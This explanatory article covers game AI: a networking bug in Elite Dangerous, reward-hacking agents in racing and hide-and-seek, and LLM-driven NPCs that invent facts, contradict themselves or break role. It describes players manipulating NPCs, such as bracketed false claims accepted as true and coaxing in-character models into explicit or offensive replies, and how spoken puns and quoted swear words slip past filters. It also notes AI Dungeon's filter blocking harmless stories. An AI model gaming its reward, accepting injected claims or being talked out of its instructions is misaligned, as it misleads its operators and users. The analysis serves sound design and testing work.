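In May 2016 the British studio Frontier released an update called *The Engineers* for its space game *Elite Dangerous*. Players soon complained that computer-controlled ships were far too dangerous. Eurogamer reported that even experienced players were afraid to leave port in anything but a combat ship or a very fast one.

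Frontier's *NPC AI update* blamed a networking issue that had let these ships merge the statistics of different weapons. One result was a rail gun with a pulse laser's rate of fire. The upgraded weapons introduced in the update made the effect worse.

The programmer who fixed the fault, Mark Allen (2016), in *2.1 Discussion on AI weapon spam "rate of fire" bug*, explained how it worked. The game describes each weapon with 40 to 50 values, such as its range and how many shots it fires at once. The weapon finds its values through a pointer, a record of where they are in the computer's memory. Frontier had changed how these pointers worked so that players could modify their weapons. The fault then arose in four steps:

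1. One player's computer controls a computer-controlled ship. When that player moves out of range, another player's computer takes over.
2. After some of these handovers, the pointer of a rail gun led to the values of another weapon, such as the slugshot, which fires 12 shots at once.
3. The software used the slugshot's values to decide when to fire and how much power to use, and ordered 12 shots.
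4. A separate part of the game still treated the weapon as a rail gun, so it fired 12 rail gun shots.

The fault could combine almost any two weapons. In his tests, Allen saw a huge plasma accelerator fire in every frame because it was using the values of a beam laser. One player asked why the attacking ships didn't overheat. The heat also came from the wrong weapon's values, so a ship could fire 12 rail gun shots and generate only the heat of a slugshot.

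The game's automatic checks missed the error because the values were valid for a different weapon. Players' own ships never had the problem. As Allen pointed out, players can't move out of range of themselves, so their ships never change computers.

The characters received the wrong weapon data. In Allen's account, they never compare, choose or design weapons, and a much less skilful pilot would have received the same impossible rail gun. Many news reports nevertheless credited the characters with inventing the weapons. PC Gamer's *Elite Dangerous patch stops AI developing WMDs* claimed that "the AI was building entirely new WMDs", and UploadVR's *Elite Dangerous Developers Accidentally Create A Skynet-Style Rogue AI* linked the weapons to the update's new crafting system. Frontier's own statement that the fault "allowed the NPC AI to merge weapon stats" made such reports easy to believe.

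### Why the cause was hard to find

The same update deliberately made the pilots more skilful. Before its release, Frontier announced that high-ranking pilots would save their missiles until a target's shields were down, try harder to avoid damage, and retreat to recharge their own shields. They would also make fewer of the mistakes that the designers had programmed into weaker opponents.

A player who lost a ship in seconds might therefore have faced a better pilot, an upgraded weapon or a weapon that should not have been possible. Players also reported attacks for no apparent reason, and high-ranking opponents were more common than Frontier wanted. Either problem could also lead to the loss of a ship.

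Frontier first responded by removing almost all the upgrades from computer-controlled ships, as it announced in *NPC AI Engineers and Bi Weave Shields*. It wanted to review "the effectiveness of the AI on its own". But Allen later explained that the fault occurred more often when a session had more modified weapons, so removing the upgrades made the merged weapons rarer as well as weakening the ordinary ones. If players then survived longer, Frontier couldn't tell which change had helped.

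Video evidence was also unreliable. Depending on which computer had the fault, the extra shots were either real or, more often, a visual effect that did no damage. A player could film a rail gun firing 12 times at once and then be killed by ordinary shots.

It is not clear why nobody reported the fault when players tested the update before its release. One tester suggested that he had missed it because he mostly played alone or in a private group. That fits Allen's explanation, since a ship can't pass to another player's computer when there is no other player. Twelve rail gun shots at once would be wrong regardless of the pilot's skill, so the game could have found the fault more directly by recording how often each weapon fired and comparing this with the weapon's normal rate.

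Frontier released the fix in early June. Brett C of Frontier listed it in the patch notes as "Fix NPCs ending up with overpowered hybrid weapons". The same patch made the highest-ranking opponents rarer and stopped some characters from attacking players on their own side. Frontier had insisted days earlier that it had not reduced the pilots' skill, and nothing in the notes contradicts this. Because the patch made all these changes at once, players could not tell from an easier game how much of the earlier difficulty the merged weapons had caused.

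### Training by reward

In reinforcement learning, or training by reward, the designer writes a formula that awards points. The character, which researchers call an agent, tries different actions over many practice runs. After each batch of runs, the software adjusts the agent's neural network to make actions that led to more points more likely.

The agent usually learns to maximise a total in which later rewards count for less:

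*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + *γ*³*r*₃ + …

Here *r*₀ is the reward now, *r*₁ is the reward one step later, and *γ* is a number slightly below 1. If *γ* is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value. Anything that isn't in the reward doesn't count, even if it seems obvious to the designer.

Suppose a designer wants an agent to race well and fairly, and gives it one point for each metre it gains on its rivals. Ramming a rival off the road gains 40 metres, so the agent learns to ram. The designer then adds a penalty for every collision. The penalty must exceed 40 points to make ramming a bad choice.

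But fair overtaking also risks contact. If an attempt gains 15 metres (worth 15 points) on average and has a 40% chance of causing light contact, a 40-point penalty subtracts an average of 16 points per attempt, so the agent would do better never to overtake. Overtaking is worthwhile only if the penalty is below 37.5 points (15 divided by 0.4), so no single penalty produces both clean driving and overtaking.

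A racing game can use two penalties to discourage ramming without discouraging overtaking. If the game deducts 20 points for any contact and another 30 for deliberate ramming, an attempt to overtake earns seven points on average and ramming loses ten. The game must then detect deliberate ramming, which is harder than detecting that two cars have touched. If it counts only collisions from behind as ramming, the agent may learn to push rivals off the road from the side.

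Sony AI faced this problem with Gran Turismo Sophy, an agent that drives cars in the *Gran Turismo* racing games. In the version its researchers described in 2022, the agent earned reward for progress around the track and lost it for leaving the track or colliding with other cars. The researchers also used separate penalties for hitting a car from behind and for other unsporting collisions. These penalties only approximate fair driving. In real races, stewards judge who caused a collision, considering factors such as who had a right to the corner.

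An agent can also earn its reward by exploiting a weakness in the game's physics. In a 2019 experiment at OpenAI, simulated agents played hide-and-seek. The hiders earned reward when no seeker could see them, and the seekers earned it when they could see a hider. The hiders learned to build shelters from movable walls and boxes. The seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls, so the hiders began locking the ramps in place before the search started.

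The seekers then learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter. They could do this because the simulation let an agent move itself even when it was not standing on the floor, and any box it was holding moved with it. The seekers earned the reward as the researchers had written it, but the researchers had not intended boxes to be ridden. Game designers could correct the physics or penalise the trick. Correcting the physics would be safer, because an agent penalised for riding boxes might learn to ride other objects.

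### Trained characters in commercial games

Some large studios now sell games with trained characters. Sony AI (2025) announced that Sophy 2.1 came to the Custom Race mode of *Gran Turismo 7* on 27 March 2025. In December, the game's publisher released a paid add-on in which Sophy 3.0 drives the rival cars. PlayStation Blog's *Gran Turismo 7 Spec III & Power Pack DLC available December 4* gives the price as $29.99 and lists 50 new events, including 24-hour races. Gran Turismo promotes the new version as its most realistic but publishes no collision rates with that claim, so buyers can't tell whether it also drives more fairly.

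*ARC Raiders*, a shooter that the Swedish studio Embark released in October 2025, uses training only for movement. Its enemies include large walking robots that players can push over or shoot the legs off. In 80 Level's *Inside the Magic of Machine Learning That Powers Enemy AI*, Martin Singh-Blom, who leads machine learning research at Embark, gives the example of a robot with a box in its way. A behaviour tree decides that the robot should go forward, and the trained network decides whether to climb over the box or walk round it. The studio also uses scoring for some decisions. The flying enemies need no training, because ordinary control methods work well for them.

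A robot that has lost several legs may be unable to walk. Kicevski (2026), in *Arc Raiders' enemies quietly cheat physics with an under-the-hood "magic" aid*, describes how Embark dealt with this. The robot earns reward for chasing players, and the game lets it apply small forces that real physics would not allow. It loses reward if it uses these forces too much. This makes them a last resort, as the penalty for theft does for stealing in the villager's formula. The designers accept the cheating as long as the movement looks natural.

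Many players believed the robots were learning from them, because the robots seemed to search favourite hiding places and squeeze into ever smaller spaces. Virgil Watkins, the game's design director, denied this in PC Gamer's *Congrats, you played yourself, Arc Raiders' machines aren't actually learning*. He said machine learning was "literally only for teaching them to walk and navigate the environment", and that people had written the attacks and other behaviour. Embark's publicity may have added to the confusion. The summary of a conference talk by Singh-Blom (2026), in *Learning to Move*, described robots that the studio had taught to "fight with intent".

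The players were right that the robots had changed. Singh-Blom explains that when the team sees something interesting, perhaps in a player's video, it may build training exercises that encourage more of it. The team also replaced the robots' original system for sensing the ground, which measured heights from above and failed indoors. After that, robots could suddenly find their way through buildings, which a player hiding inside could easily take for learning.

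Training is still expensive. A team of five to ten people worked on the movement system for years, and Embark nearly abandoned it several times because the animation didn't look good enough. Singh-Blom says the studio kept it mainly because the game's designers valued the unplanned situations it produced.

### Which surprises designers want

Embark's staff once watched a video of a leaper, one of the jumping robots, inside a dome they hadn't known it could enter. They never found out how it got in, and they were delighted. Singh-Blom says that with millions of players, one-in-a-million events happen all the time. If two million players each meet ten robots a day, a one-in-a-million event will happen about 20 times a day. A hundred testers each meeting 50 robots a day would wait 200 days, on average, to see it once. Players have therefore often already seen a behaviour by the time designers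 decide whether they like it.

According to GamesBeat, Pagliarulo was happy to call unplanned behaviour "emergent" until it broke a quest. By that test, a villager stealing a loaf is acceptable, but addicts killing a merchant the player needs is a fault. The test is useful because a studio can check whether the player can still finish the quest. But it would not have identified the weapons in *Elite Dangerous* as a fault, since they made the game miserable without necessarily making any mission impossible.

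Another test is whether players can understand what happened and respond. Singh-Blom says his team designs each enemy around principles instead of fixed patterns, so that players can learn what it is trying to do. A pilot who saves missiles until a target's shields are down passes this test, because the player can learn to protect the shields. A rail gun that fires 12 shots at once fails it, because nothing about the attacking ship warns the player and no tactic reliably helps.

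Designers can also disagree with players or have mixed feelings themselves. Embark was delighted, but a player who had been using the dome as a safe hiding place may not have been. Allen admitted that he loved the "insane weapons" he had just removed, and suggested that Frontier add them on purpose next time.

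## Game characters that speak through a language model

A scripted shopkeeper can say only the lines a writer has given him. If developers connect him to a large language model, players can say anything to him and get a new answer each time. The designers then write a description of the shopkeeper instead of his lines, so a player is usually the first person to read or hear what he says.

### One exchange, step by step

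Suppose a merchant sells a sword for 50 coins. A player with 40 coins says into a microphone, "I'll give you forty for the sword." The software then goes through five steps, and a fault can occur at each one.

1. **Transcription.** A speech recogniser turns the recording into text. It may write "fourteen" instead of "forty". A player who types skips this step.
2. **Assembling the prompt.** The game combines the player's words with a description of the merchant, the recent conversation, any stored memories and a summary of the game state. The summary may leave out the price or give yesterday's.
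3. **Generation.** The language model writes an answer, such as "Forty it is. The sword is yours." It may invent a fact, contradict something the merchant said earlier or drop out of his role.
4. **Speech.** A second program reads the answer aloud. It may mispronounce a name, or the answer may come so late that the player has walked away.
5. **Action.** The game translates the answer into something it can do, such as moving the sword to the player's bag. It may pick the wrong action or none.

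PUBG Ally, an AI teammate for the shooter *PUBG: Battlegrounds*, combines a language model with a behaviour tree. The language model interprets requests, decides what to do and writes Ally's speech. The behaviour tree aims, moves and returns fire, so Ally can fight without waiting for the language model. The South Korean company KRAFTON offered Ally to players as a test from 17 to 30 June 2026. Ally's developers described it in an interview on the website of NVIDIA, which supplied the speech recogniser and the language model.

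Developers can also hide some of the delay. The detective game *The Interview*, described in *Symbolically Scaffolded Play* (Figueiredo and Elumeze, 2025), sends each sentence to the speech program as soon as the model finishes it, so the character can start talking while the model is still writing. But this means no program can check the whole answer before the player hears the first sentence.

### Inventing facts about the world

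A language model continues its prompt with likely text. If the prompt lacks a fact, the model often fills the gap with something plausible from its training data, which covers the real world much better than the game world.

In *Where Winds Meet*, a role-playing game by the Chinese company Everstone Studio, some characters answer through a language model. The studio's PlayStation Blog post *Where Winds Meet* (2025) gives the game's launch date as 14 November 2025 and its setting as China's Five Dynasties and Ten Kingdoms period, in the tenth century. GamingBolt's *What’s the Deal With Where Winds Meet’s NPC Chatbots?* (2025) reports that characters have recommended ketchup with meals, although tomatoes did not reach China until about 600 years after that period.

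PC Gamer's *Wuxia MMO Where Winds Meet is full of AI chatbot NPCs* describes an exchange in which a player asked a guard called Zhao Dali what to cook with ketchup and potatoes. The guard correctly objected that China had no tomatoes at the time. But he suggested deep-frying the potatoes, which were also unknown there because they too come from the Americas.

KRAFTON tried to prevent such mistakes by limiting Ally to one map and one mode, and by training it on a fixed list of items. The list was divided into items Ally could use, items it could only recognise and items that didn't exist there. For facts about the current match, the model requested a short report from the game, such as "24/30 bullets in the magazine". The developers trained it to request a new report instead of relying on an old one.

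This works for facts that the game records. It can't help with a merchant's childhood or his opinion of the king unless a writer has put them in a file. The model may also skip the request or misread the report, and KRAFTON gives no figures for how often Ally does either.

### Contradicting earlier statements

*LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (Mian, Bradbury and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 42 papers on game characters that speak through a language model and found that the characters "routinely contradict themselves" within a single session. None of the systems stayed coherent from one session to the next.

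A character can contradict itself because a prompt has limited room, so the game has to drop or summarise the older parts of a long conversation. Suppose there is room for 50 exchanges, and in the first one a merchant says that his brother is dead. By the 51st exchange that line has gone, and the model may write that the brother is coming to supper.

A character can also contradict itself when the earlier line is still in its prompt. According to GamingBolt, the character Zhao Dali accepted that a player was expecting his child, and then that the child had died at the age of 25. The conversation was probably short enough for both claims to fit in the prompt. The model seems to have agreed with whatever the player typed last.

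Stored notes help a character recall particular facts. Ally keeps a profile of each player, including their name and favourite weapons, and a record of past matches. One player mentioned their name once, and Ally used it in the next match. KRAFTON describes these notes as covering the player and the matches, so they wouldn't necessarily stop Ally from contradicting its own opinions.

Contradictions are also hard to count, because designers sometimes want them. In *The Interview*, a suspect called Mark falsely confesses to protect the real killer, and his story is supposed to be inconsistent. A program that searched for contradictions would flag these intended ones as errors. To distinguish them from real errors, it would need information about what Mark believes, what he is hiding and which lies he has agreed to tell.

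### Leaving the role

When Zhao Dali explained the ketchup problem, he said that tomatoes weren't known in China "back then", although he was talking about his own time. The statement is accurate, so it would pass a check against a history book, but a tenth-century guard couldn't have made it.

The character's role is usually a set of instructions in the prompt, and the model receives the player's words as part of the same text. Of the 42 papers that Mian and colleagues reviewed, 37 relied on such instructions, which require few resources, but a determined player can get around them. In a study of the mystery game *Vaudeville*, players deliberately talked characters out of their roles and shared the wording that worked. Kotaku reports that a player of *Where Winds Meet* flirted with a character until it produced a raunchy reply. PC Gamer had seen nothing in that game as bad as Darth Vader's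 offensive speech in *Fortnite*.

### The merchant who never hands over the sword

When a merchant who speaks through a language model says, "Forty it is. The sword is yours," the line is only text or audio and doesn't change the game state. Unless another part of the program makes the trade, the merchant still has the sword, the player still has the 40 coins, and the player thinks the game is broken or the merchant is a cheat.

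How the developers connect a character's speech to the game state determines whether the player gets an honest answer. The table shows three ways to connect them, using the example of a game whose rules don't allow discounts.

| Design | What the player hears | What the game does |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes only speech | "Forty it is. The sword is yours." | Nothing |
| The model writes speech and a command to sell, at the same time | "Forty it is. The sword is yours." | Rejects the command, because the price is 50 |
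| The model writes a command, the game checks it, and the model then writes the speech | "I can't go below fifty." | Rejects the command before the merchant speaks |

In 15 of the 42 papers, the model could only speak, so it could not have kept any promise that required an action. In another 15, it could both speak and send commands. Most of the remaining 12 dealt with characters that act without holding conversations.

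Only the third design reliably stops the merchant from announcing a sale that fails, but it is slower. If the model takes three seconds to write the command and three more to write the speech, the player waits six seconds to hear a price. Developers could shorten the wait by having a writer prepare a few refusals in advance.

Even the third design doesn't cover promises about the future. If the merchant says, "Come back tomorrow and I'll have a shield for you," the game has no command to check today. The game would have to recognise the promise, store it and produce a shield the next day. KRAFTON automatically tests whether Ally's actions match its speech, which is easier when the promise is "I'm coming to revive you" and the match ends within the hour.

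### Players who talked their way to rewards

Players of *Where Winds Meet* found that the split between speech and game state can also help them. They can befriend characters by talking to them, and those characters later send them presents. All Things How, a gaming guide site, describes a hidden check on whether the conversation has met a particular condition. For example, a character might want the player to find some treasure.

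PCGamesN reports two ways players can satisfy these characters without doing what they ask. In the first, the player repeats the end of whatever the character says as a question, as the hero of the *Metal Gear* games does. If the character tells the player to find the buried treasure chest, the player asks, "The buried treasure chest?" After enough of this, the character thanks the player and ends the conversation. The second copies the characters' habit of describing their own actions in brackets. Players type in brackets that they have done what the character wanted, such as giving it a cat that does not exist, and the character accepts this as true.

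The bracket trick suggests that the game checks the conversation and not the player's inventory. The designers presumably wanted players to find the treasure, but the game seems to reward them for saying they have found it. If so, this is a specification gap. The fix is easy for treasure, since the game can check the player's inventory. Zhao Dali's task is harder to fix. He lacks confidence and the player has to cheer him up, which happens only in the conversation, so the game's only record of his mood is the model's interpretation of the text.

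Some consequences of speech in the game do look intended. GamingBolt describes a character called Fu Lubao, who threatens the player over some treasure and attacks if the player calls him a "little guy" and refuses to hand it over.

The studio had limited the damage in advance. The presents are minor items, according to All Things How, and GamingBolt found that these characters neither replace the main ones nor affect the game's story. PCGamesN's writer thought the trick was funny. It would be more serious if it worked on a merchant with rare swords that players can sell to each other.

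### What researchers have measured

Mian and colleagues searched three academic databases for papers from January 2022 to February 2026 and found 377 records. Screening left 50, and they dropped eight of those for low quality.

The remaining 42 papers contain few measurements of the faults described above. Thirteen name invented facts as the main safety concern, but papers in the field rarely measure how often characters invent things or how long they stay consistent. Although 32 papers treat delay as a problem, only seven report delay times. Two include safeguards that operate during play. Sixteen have no baseline for comparison. The studies with players typically had 25 to 30 participants, often students from one place.

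The review is itself limited, because more than half of its papers are about agents in simulations and virtual worlds such as *Minecraft*, not characters built for players to talk to. It also leaves out industry reports, so it can't show how well commercial studios measure these things in private.

Mian and colleagues identify six barriers to commercial use:

| Barrier | Why it matters |
|---|---|
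| Delay | Answers from large models on remote servers took between 2.6 and 15 seconds |
| Quality control | A studio can't review every line in advance. One team found that GPT filled gaps in short personality descriptions with violence nobody wanted |
| Cost | A million daily players with 50 exchanges each would generate 50 million requests a day |
| Multiplayer games | The systems assume one player per character. In a shared world, one player could manipulate a character for everyone |
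| Age ratings | A studio can't guarantee a rating if the character might say almost anything |
| Languages | Models work worse outside English, and each language may need its own version |

In the researchers' illustration, 50 million requests a day at a twentieth of a cent each would cost $25,000 a day. A player who paid for the game once may keep talking to its characters for years.

*Where Winds Meet* and the Ally test show that studios can release such characters anyway. Ally speaks English, Korean and Chinese, with separate training data for each. KRAFTON tried models on remote servers and found them too slow, so it put a small one on the player's own computer, which also avoids a fee for each request. But the makers of one game in the review found that their small model couldn't give characters distinct personalities. None of the 42 papers measured how much quality a smaller model loses.

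### Why testing breaks down

A tester checks a scripted merchant by loading a saved game, offering 40 coins and comparing the merchant's reply with the line in the script. If the reply is right once, it will be right every time until somebody changes the game.

A language model usually picks each word at random according to the probabilities it has computed, so the same offer can get a different answer each time. Developers can make it always pick the most probable word, but Mian and colleagues point out that a small change in the context can still change the answer. The context will differ at least slightly for each player, because it includes the conversation they had before asking for the sword.

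One correct answer shows very little about how often a character fails. If testers make a character the same offer 300 times without a fault, the true fault rate could still be about 1%, since at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing no faults in 300 trials (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). To rule out a rate of one in 100,000 with the same confidence, they would need about 300,000 answers without a fault. In 50 million daily exchanges, a fault that rare would still occur about 500 times.

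The tester also has no single correct answer to compare the character's replies with. "Fifty, or no sword" and "My price hasn't changed since breakfast" are both correct but have no words in common. A person or another language model has to judge the replies, and the second model also makes mistakes.

Faults are also hard to reproduce. If a player reports that the merchant gave away his shop, the developers need the exact prompt, the model version and the random numbers the software used. If the company that runs the model has withdrawn that version, the developers can't reproduce the fault even with a complete record. Two *Minecraft* agents in the review already depend on versions that are no longer available.

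KRAFTON's solution was to run automatic tests that checked whether Ally used its tools properly and whether its speech matched its actions, instead of checking for exact lines. The team then compared versions in live matches and refined Ally with feedback from more than a thousand players. Such comparisons can show which of two versions players prefer, but a thousand players are too few to reveal most rare faults.

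### What stricter control gains and costs

Designers can try to prevent faults by giving the model more detailed instructions. Figueiredo and Elumeze tested this with *The Interview*, a game in which the player questions two suspects, Sarah and Mark, and reports to a senior detective. GPT-4o wrote the lines for all three characters.

One version of the game had a detailed prompt with personalities, rules of behaviour and triggers, such as Mark becoming defensive if the player said "you're lying". The other had only a general description of each role. Ten people played both versions for about half an hour each, five starting with each version, without knowing how they differed. After each session they rated 28 statements on a scale from 1 to 5.

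None of the 28 ratings differed reliably between the versions. The average rating was 4.28 for the detailed prompt and 4.07 for the loose one. The largest gap was in whether players had noticed repetitive or unnatural content, with players of the detailed version agreeing more that they had (3.43 against 2.57). In their comments, players called the detailed version "steady" but sometimes "on-rails", and the loose one "livelier" but sometimes confusing.

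Ten players are too few to support Figueiredo and Elumeze's claim that their findings "overturn" the assumption that tighter constraints make a game better. A study this small will usually miss all but very large differences, and delays and misheard speech disrupted both versions. The experiment does suggest that players notice such breakdowns more readily than careful wording in a prompt they never see.

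In a follow-up, the researchers tied the dialogue more closely to stored facts. For each question, software searched the game's background story and the earlier conversation, then gave the model only the relevant parts and the rules that applied to the character at that moment. GPT-4o scored the answers to 60 scripted inputs on a scale of 1 to 4. The senior detective became more consistent, but the suspects' scores fell from 3.20 to 2.75 for variety and from 3.50 to 2.85 for relevance, although the paper elsewhere describes Sarah as hardly affected.

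The score for avoiding contradictions fell negligibly, from 3.33 to 3.17 across all characters. The detailed prompt already included the background story, so the test compared two ways of supplying the facts and can't show what happens without them. The same model wrote and judged the lines, and no players took part.

A planner gives firmer control over what a character does. In *LLM Reasoner and Automated Planner*, a man called Peter is trapped in a burning car. The software lists the goals possible at that moment, such as saving Peter or putting out the fire, and the language model picks one. A planner then works out the actions, so the character can't try to use an extinguisher that isn't there. In tests, the characters consistently tried to rescue Peter or help in some other way, but the model's choice of goal was still not fully predictable. A firefighter whose description gave priority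 to fires usually, but not always, put them out first.

The drawback is that a character can pursue only the kinds of goal that programmers have written. This test had five, and none of them let a character warn passers-by to stand back. A merchant built this way might be able to sell at 50, come down to 45 or refuse. He would never sell a sword the player can't pay for, but he would also turn down a player who offered to guard the shop for a week in exchange, even if the offer was a good one. Since the planner controls only actions, he would need a separate check to stop him from announcing a sale he had decided against.

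Munk, Valdivia and Burelli (2026), in *High-quality generation of dynamic game content via small language models*, restrict the model even more. In their design for a medieval game, the player collects gossip about a rival and takes it to a scribe, and a small model writes an insulting poster of up to 500 characters. Ordinary code decides how much the rival's reputation suffers, so a badly written poster may be a bad joke but can't change the result. The software can also discard a poor poster and generate another while the player watches a short scripted scene. But Munk and colleagues used other language models to judge the posters, and how to do that on a player's own computer is still an open question. The design also doesn't let the player talk to any characters.

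Another system in Mian and colleagues' review uses the language model only before release, to write several versions of each line. During play, a simple algorithm chooses among them according to how the player responds. This removes the delay and, because designers can read every line in advance, solves most of the testing problem. But like traditional scripted characters, these characters can say only what somebody has approved, though they have many more lines.

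## Filters placed around talking game characters

When a language model writes a character's lines during play, the studio can check each line before the player hears it. In a game with a pirate captain who answers players aloud, for example, the developers can intervene at five points. The first is the system prompt, the standing instructions the developers write for the model before any player speaks.

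| Layer | What it covers | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the system prompt | Everything the model writes | Anything a persistent player can talk the model into, since nothing enforces the instructions |
| Check on the player's input | The player's words, as the speech recogniser wrote them down | Misheard words, and innocent questions that lead to offensive answers |
| Check on the reply | The text the model has written | Text that looks harmless but sounds offensive |
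| Check on the audio | The sound the player is about to hear | Lines that offend only because of something said earlier |
| Player reports | Lines that somebody heard and disliked | Lines that amused the player, or that nobody bothered to report |

When a check blocks a line, the game can generate another or play a prewritten one. Mian and colleagues found four research systems that use a fixed response or an idle animation when the model is too slow. A blocked reply could trigger the same fallback.

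Adding a second filter to a game character helps less when both filters miss the same lines. Two filters that each miss one bad line in ten would together miss one in 100 if their errors were independent. But if both check only text, both will miss a phrase that is offensive only when spoken. A second filter can also block more harmless lines. If each filter wrongly blocks a different 1% of them, the character loses 2%.

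There is little published evidence on how well these filters work in games. Only one of the 42 papers reviewed by Mian and colleagues used a moderation service to filter text. The review also includes a game for children and one for people with anxiety, and nobody had tested either against players trying to defeat its safeguards.

### How long a check can take

Suppose the captain's answer has three sentences. The model needs half a second to write each one, the text check takes 0.2 seconds, and the speech program needs 0.3 seconds to start talking. The captain starts speaking after one second if the game checks each sentence as soon as it is ready, or after two seconds if the game waits for the whole answer before checking it.

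The faster method can let half an insult through. For example, the captain might say, "Every ship has rats. Ours came aboard when your family did." Each sentence is harmless on its own, but together they form an insult. A check that also receives the previous sentence can recognise the insult and block the second sentence, but the captain has already said the first.

A check on the player's input need not add delay, because it can run while the model is generating its reply. An audio check usually adds delay, because the speech program has to produce at least a phrase before other software can analyse it. Player reports don't delay the conversation, but they arrive after someone has heard the line.

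### Darth Vader in *Fortnite*

On 16 May 2025 Epic Games added Darth Vader, the *Star Wars* villain, to its shooter *Fortnite*. Players who defeated him could recruit him to their squad and talk to him. According to PinkNews' *Fortnite issues fix after players make AI-powered Darth Vader use homophobic slurs* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model generated his dialogue, and a model from ElevenLabs turned it into speech. The family of James Earl Jones, the actor who had played Vader and who died in 2024, had approved the imitation of his voice.

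Epic told Game File that it had built instructions and filters to prevent harmful replies from Fortnite's AI Darth Vader (*AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up*). Someone who examined the game's code found prohibitions on sexual language, politics, negative body image and several other subjects. Vader would also leave the squad of any player who repeatedly tried to make him break the rules, and children could not talk to him without a parent's consent.

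PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader* (2025) reports that the Vader update went live at 7 am US Eastern time. By 8:30, people were sharing a clip of the streamer Loserfruit getting Vader to swear. About 40 minutes later, another player posted a clip in which Vader seemed to say an anti-gay slur. At 11:19, Epic announced that it had released a hotfix, a small emergency update, and that "this shouldn't happen again".

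Epic said that its filters had missed a specific variation of an expletive and that the hotfix addressed that word. In a statement quoted in GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader*, the company said it made the fix within 30 minutes of the incident. If so, the first fix was probably in place before the second clip appeared, although the player may have recorded that clip earlier. Epic separately fixed the apparent slur, explaining that Vader had been answering a prompt about "carcinogens". Insider Gaming's *Epic is Rushing To Patch AI Darth Vader Slurs in Fortnite* reported that Epic was fixing such slips quickly but that doing so was "proving tricky".

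### Repeated words and spoken jokes

Vader swore because he repeated the words of a player, Loserfruit, who had sworn at him. He quoted the swear word while telling her that "such vulgarity does not become you". People often quote a remark when they object to it, so a language model is likely to do the same. A filter that judges meaning might allow such a reply because it expresses disapproval, but Epic didn't want children to hear the word from Vader even in a rebuke.

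A text check can miss a phrase that becomes vulgar only when a speech program reads it aloud. PC Gamer also mentions evidence that Vader fell for an old prank, a made-up name that looks ordinary in writing but sounds like a vulgar phrase when spoken. The text check misses it because neither the first name nor the surname is on any list of banned words.

A text check could have caught the apparent slur if the word was in the written reply, but not if the reply contained only something that sounded similar. Epic's explanation suggests that the word was in the reply, used in a sense that is harmless in another variety of English.

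Developers can look for spoken jokes by converting each reply into phonetic symbols and searching for the sounds of forbidden phrases, ignoring the gaps between words. This is fast because it needs no finished audio, but it will produce false matches, as the wireless filter in Whakatāne did. Transcribing the finished speech and checking the transcript may not work at all, because a speech recogniser tends to output the most likely words and may turn the vulgar sound back into the innocent name.

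Reports can fail in a similar way. *Fortnite* now has many other talking characters. Epic Games' *LLM Conversations in Unreal Editor for Fortnite* explains that a player's report sends the company a text log of the conversation. Epic does not store the player's audio. An employee who reads the log silently may see nothing wrong with the name.

### What a one-word repair fixes

Blocking a word in a game character's replies stops the character from saying it, whatever the player asks. Wrongly blocking a reply does little harm because the character can say something else, whereas a forum user whose harmless post is blocked loses the post. Developers can therefore use a much longer word list on a character's replies than on players' chat.

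But the repair doesn't stop the character from repeating other rude words, so players can try the next variation. It also doesn't catch names that become vulgar when spoken. A broader repair would compare each reply with what the player has just said and block any rude word that appears in both, including unusual forms. The game could also answer all swearing with a scripted line, though a player who swears constantly would hear it often.

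### Who is responsible for an explicit reply

The Japanese company SpiralAI has a phone game that lets players chat with Ryza, the heroine of the *Atelier Ryza* role-playing games. In August 2026 it blamed players for things the character had said. *Atelier Ryza AI Chat RPG devs issue warning against players* (Zotomayor, 2026) reports that some players had used "prompt injection", here meaning wording messages to get replies the game normally restricts, including explicit, harmful and out-of-character ones.

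SpiralAI said this broke its terms of service, which forbid users from getting around technical restrictions or using generated messages for obscene purposes. It asked players to stop and said it would work with the authorities on serious cases. The same warning covered people who had extracted artwork and voice clips from the game's files.

The argument for blaming the players is that they accepted the terms and deliberately worked around a restriction, and that no developer can anticipate every wording. The argument against is that the result was foreseeable. Players had been talking characters out of their roles for years, and PC Gamer wrote that the Vader launch had gone "exactly as you'd expect". SpiralAI's terms suggest that it expected people to try. Expecting misuse does not by itself make a company responsible for it, just as expecting theft does not make a shop responsible for the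 theft, but it does make it harder for the company to claim that the replies were a surprise.

The harm a reply does depends largely on who hears it. In a private chat, a player who works to get an explicit message receives what they wanted, and any harm falls mainly on the character's owners and on people who later see a screenshot. In a *Fortnite* squad, the other players may hear the reply too, and punishing the person who provoked Vader does not protect a ten-year-old teammate who has already heard him. The terms also fit SpiralAI's complaints about out-of-character replies less well than some of its others, because a player can easily get such a reply by accident.

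Epic repaired its Darth Vader character in *Fortnite* and also had him abandon players who kept trying to make him misbehave. People who build their own talking characters in the game risk an account ban if they break the company's rules, according to Epic Games' *Developing Personas Overview in Unreal Editor for Fortnite*.

### *AI Dungeon* and the harmless stories

In 2021 the filter in the text adventure *AI Dungeon* had the opposite problem and blocked too much. The player types an action, and a language model writes what happens next, including the other characters' dialogue. Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content* reports that the game gained over a million players within six weeks of its late 2019 release. Its developer, Latitude, later switched to GPT-3, a more powerful model from OpenAI.

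OpenAI's monitoring revealed that some players were typing words that led Latitude's game to write sexual stories about children. According to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*, OpenAI demanded immediate action. Latitude explains in *OpenAI and Filters* that it could either build its own filter in a very short time or adopt OpenAI's, which also barred sex and fantasy violence. It built its own and began testing it on 26 April 2021 without telling players.

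Latitude meant the filter to block only sexual content involving minors. Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* describes two harmless stories that the filter blocked. One was about a ballerina with a twisted ankle, and the filter was triggered just after the player used a swear word. In the other, the filter stopped a mother from hugging her children goodbye before work. Utah Business reports that mentioning an eight-year-old laptop also triggered the filter. Players also posted screenshots of stories that the filter should have blocked but didn't.

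The laptop case suggests that the filter reacted to certain words with little regard for context. Techdirt calls the filter a blocklist, but Latitude referred to a "model" at the time, so it remains unclear how the filter worked.

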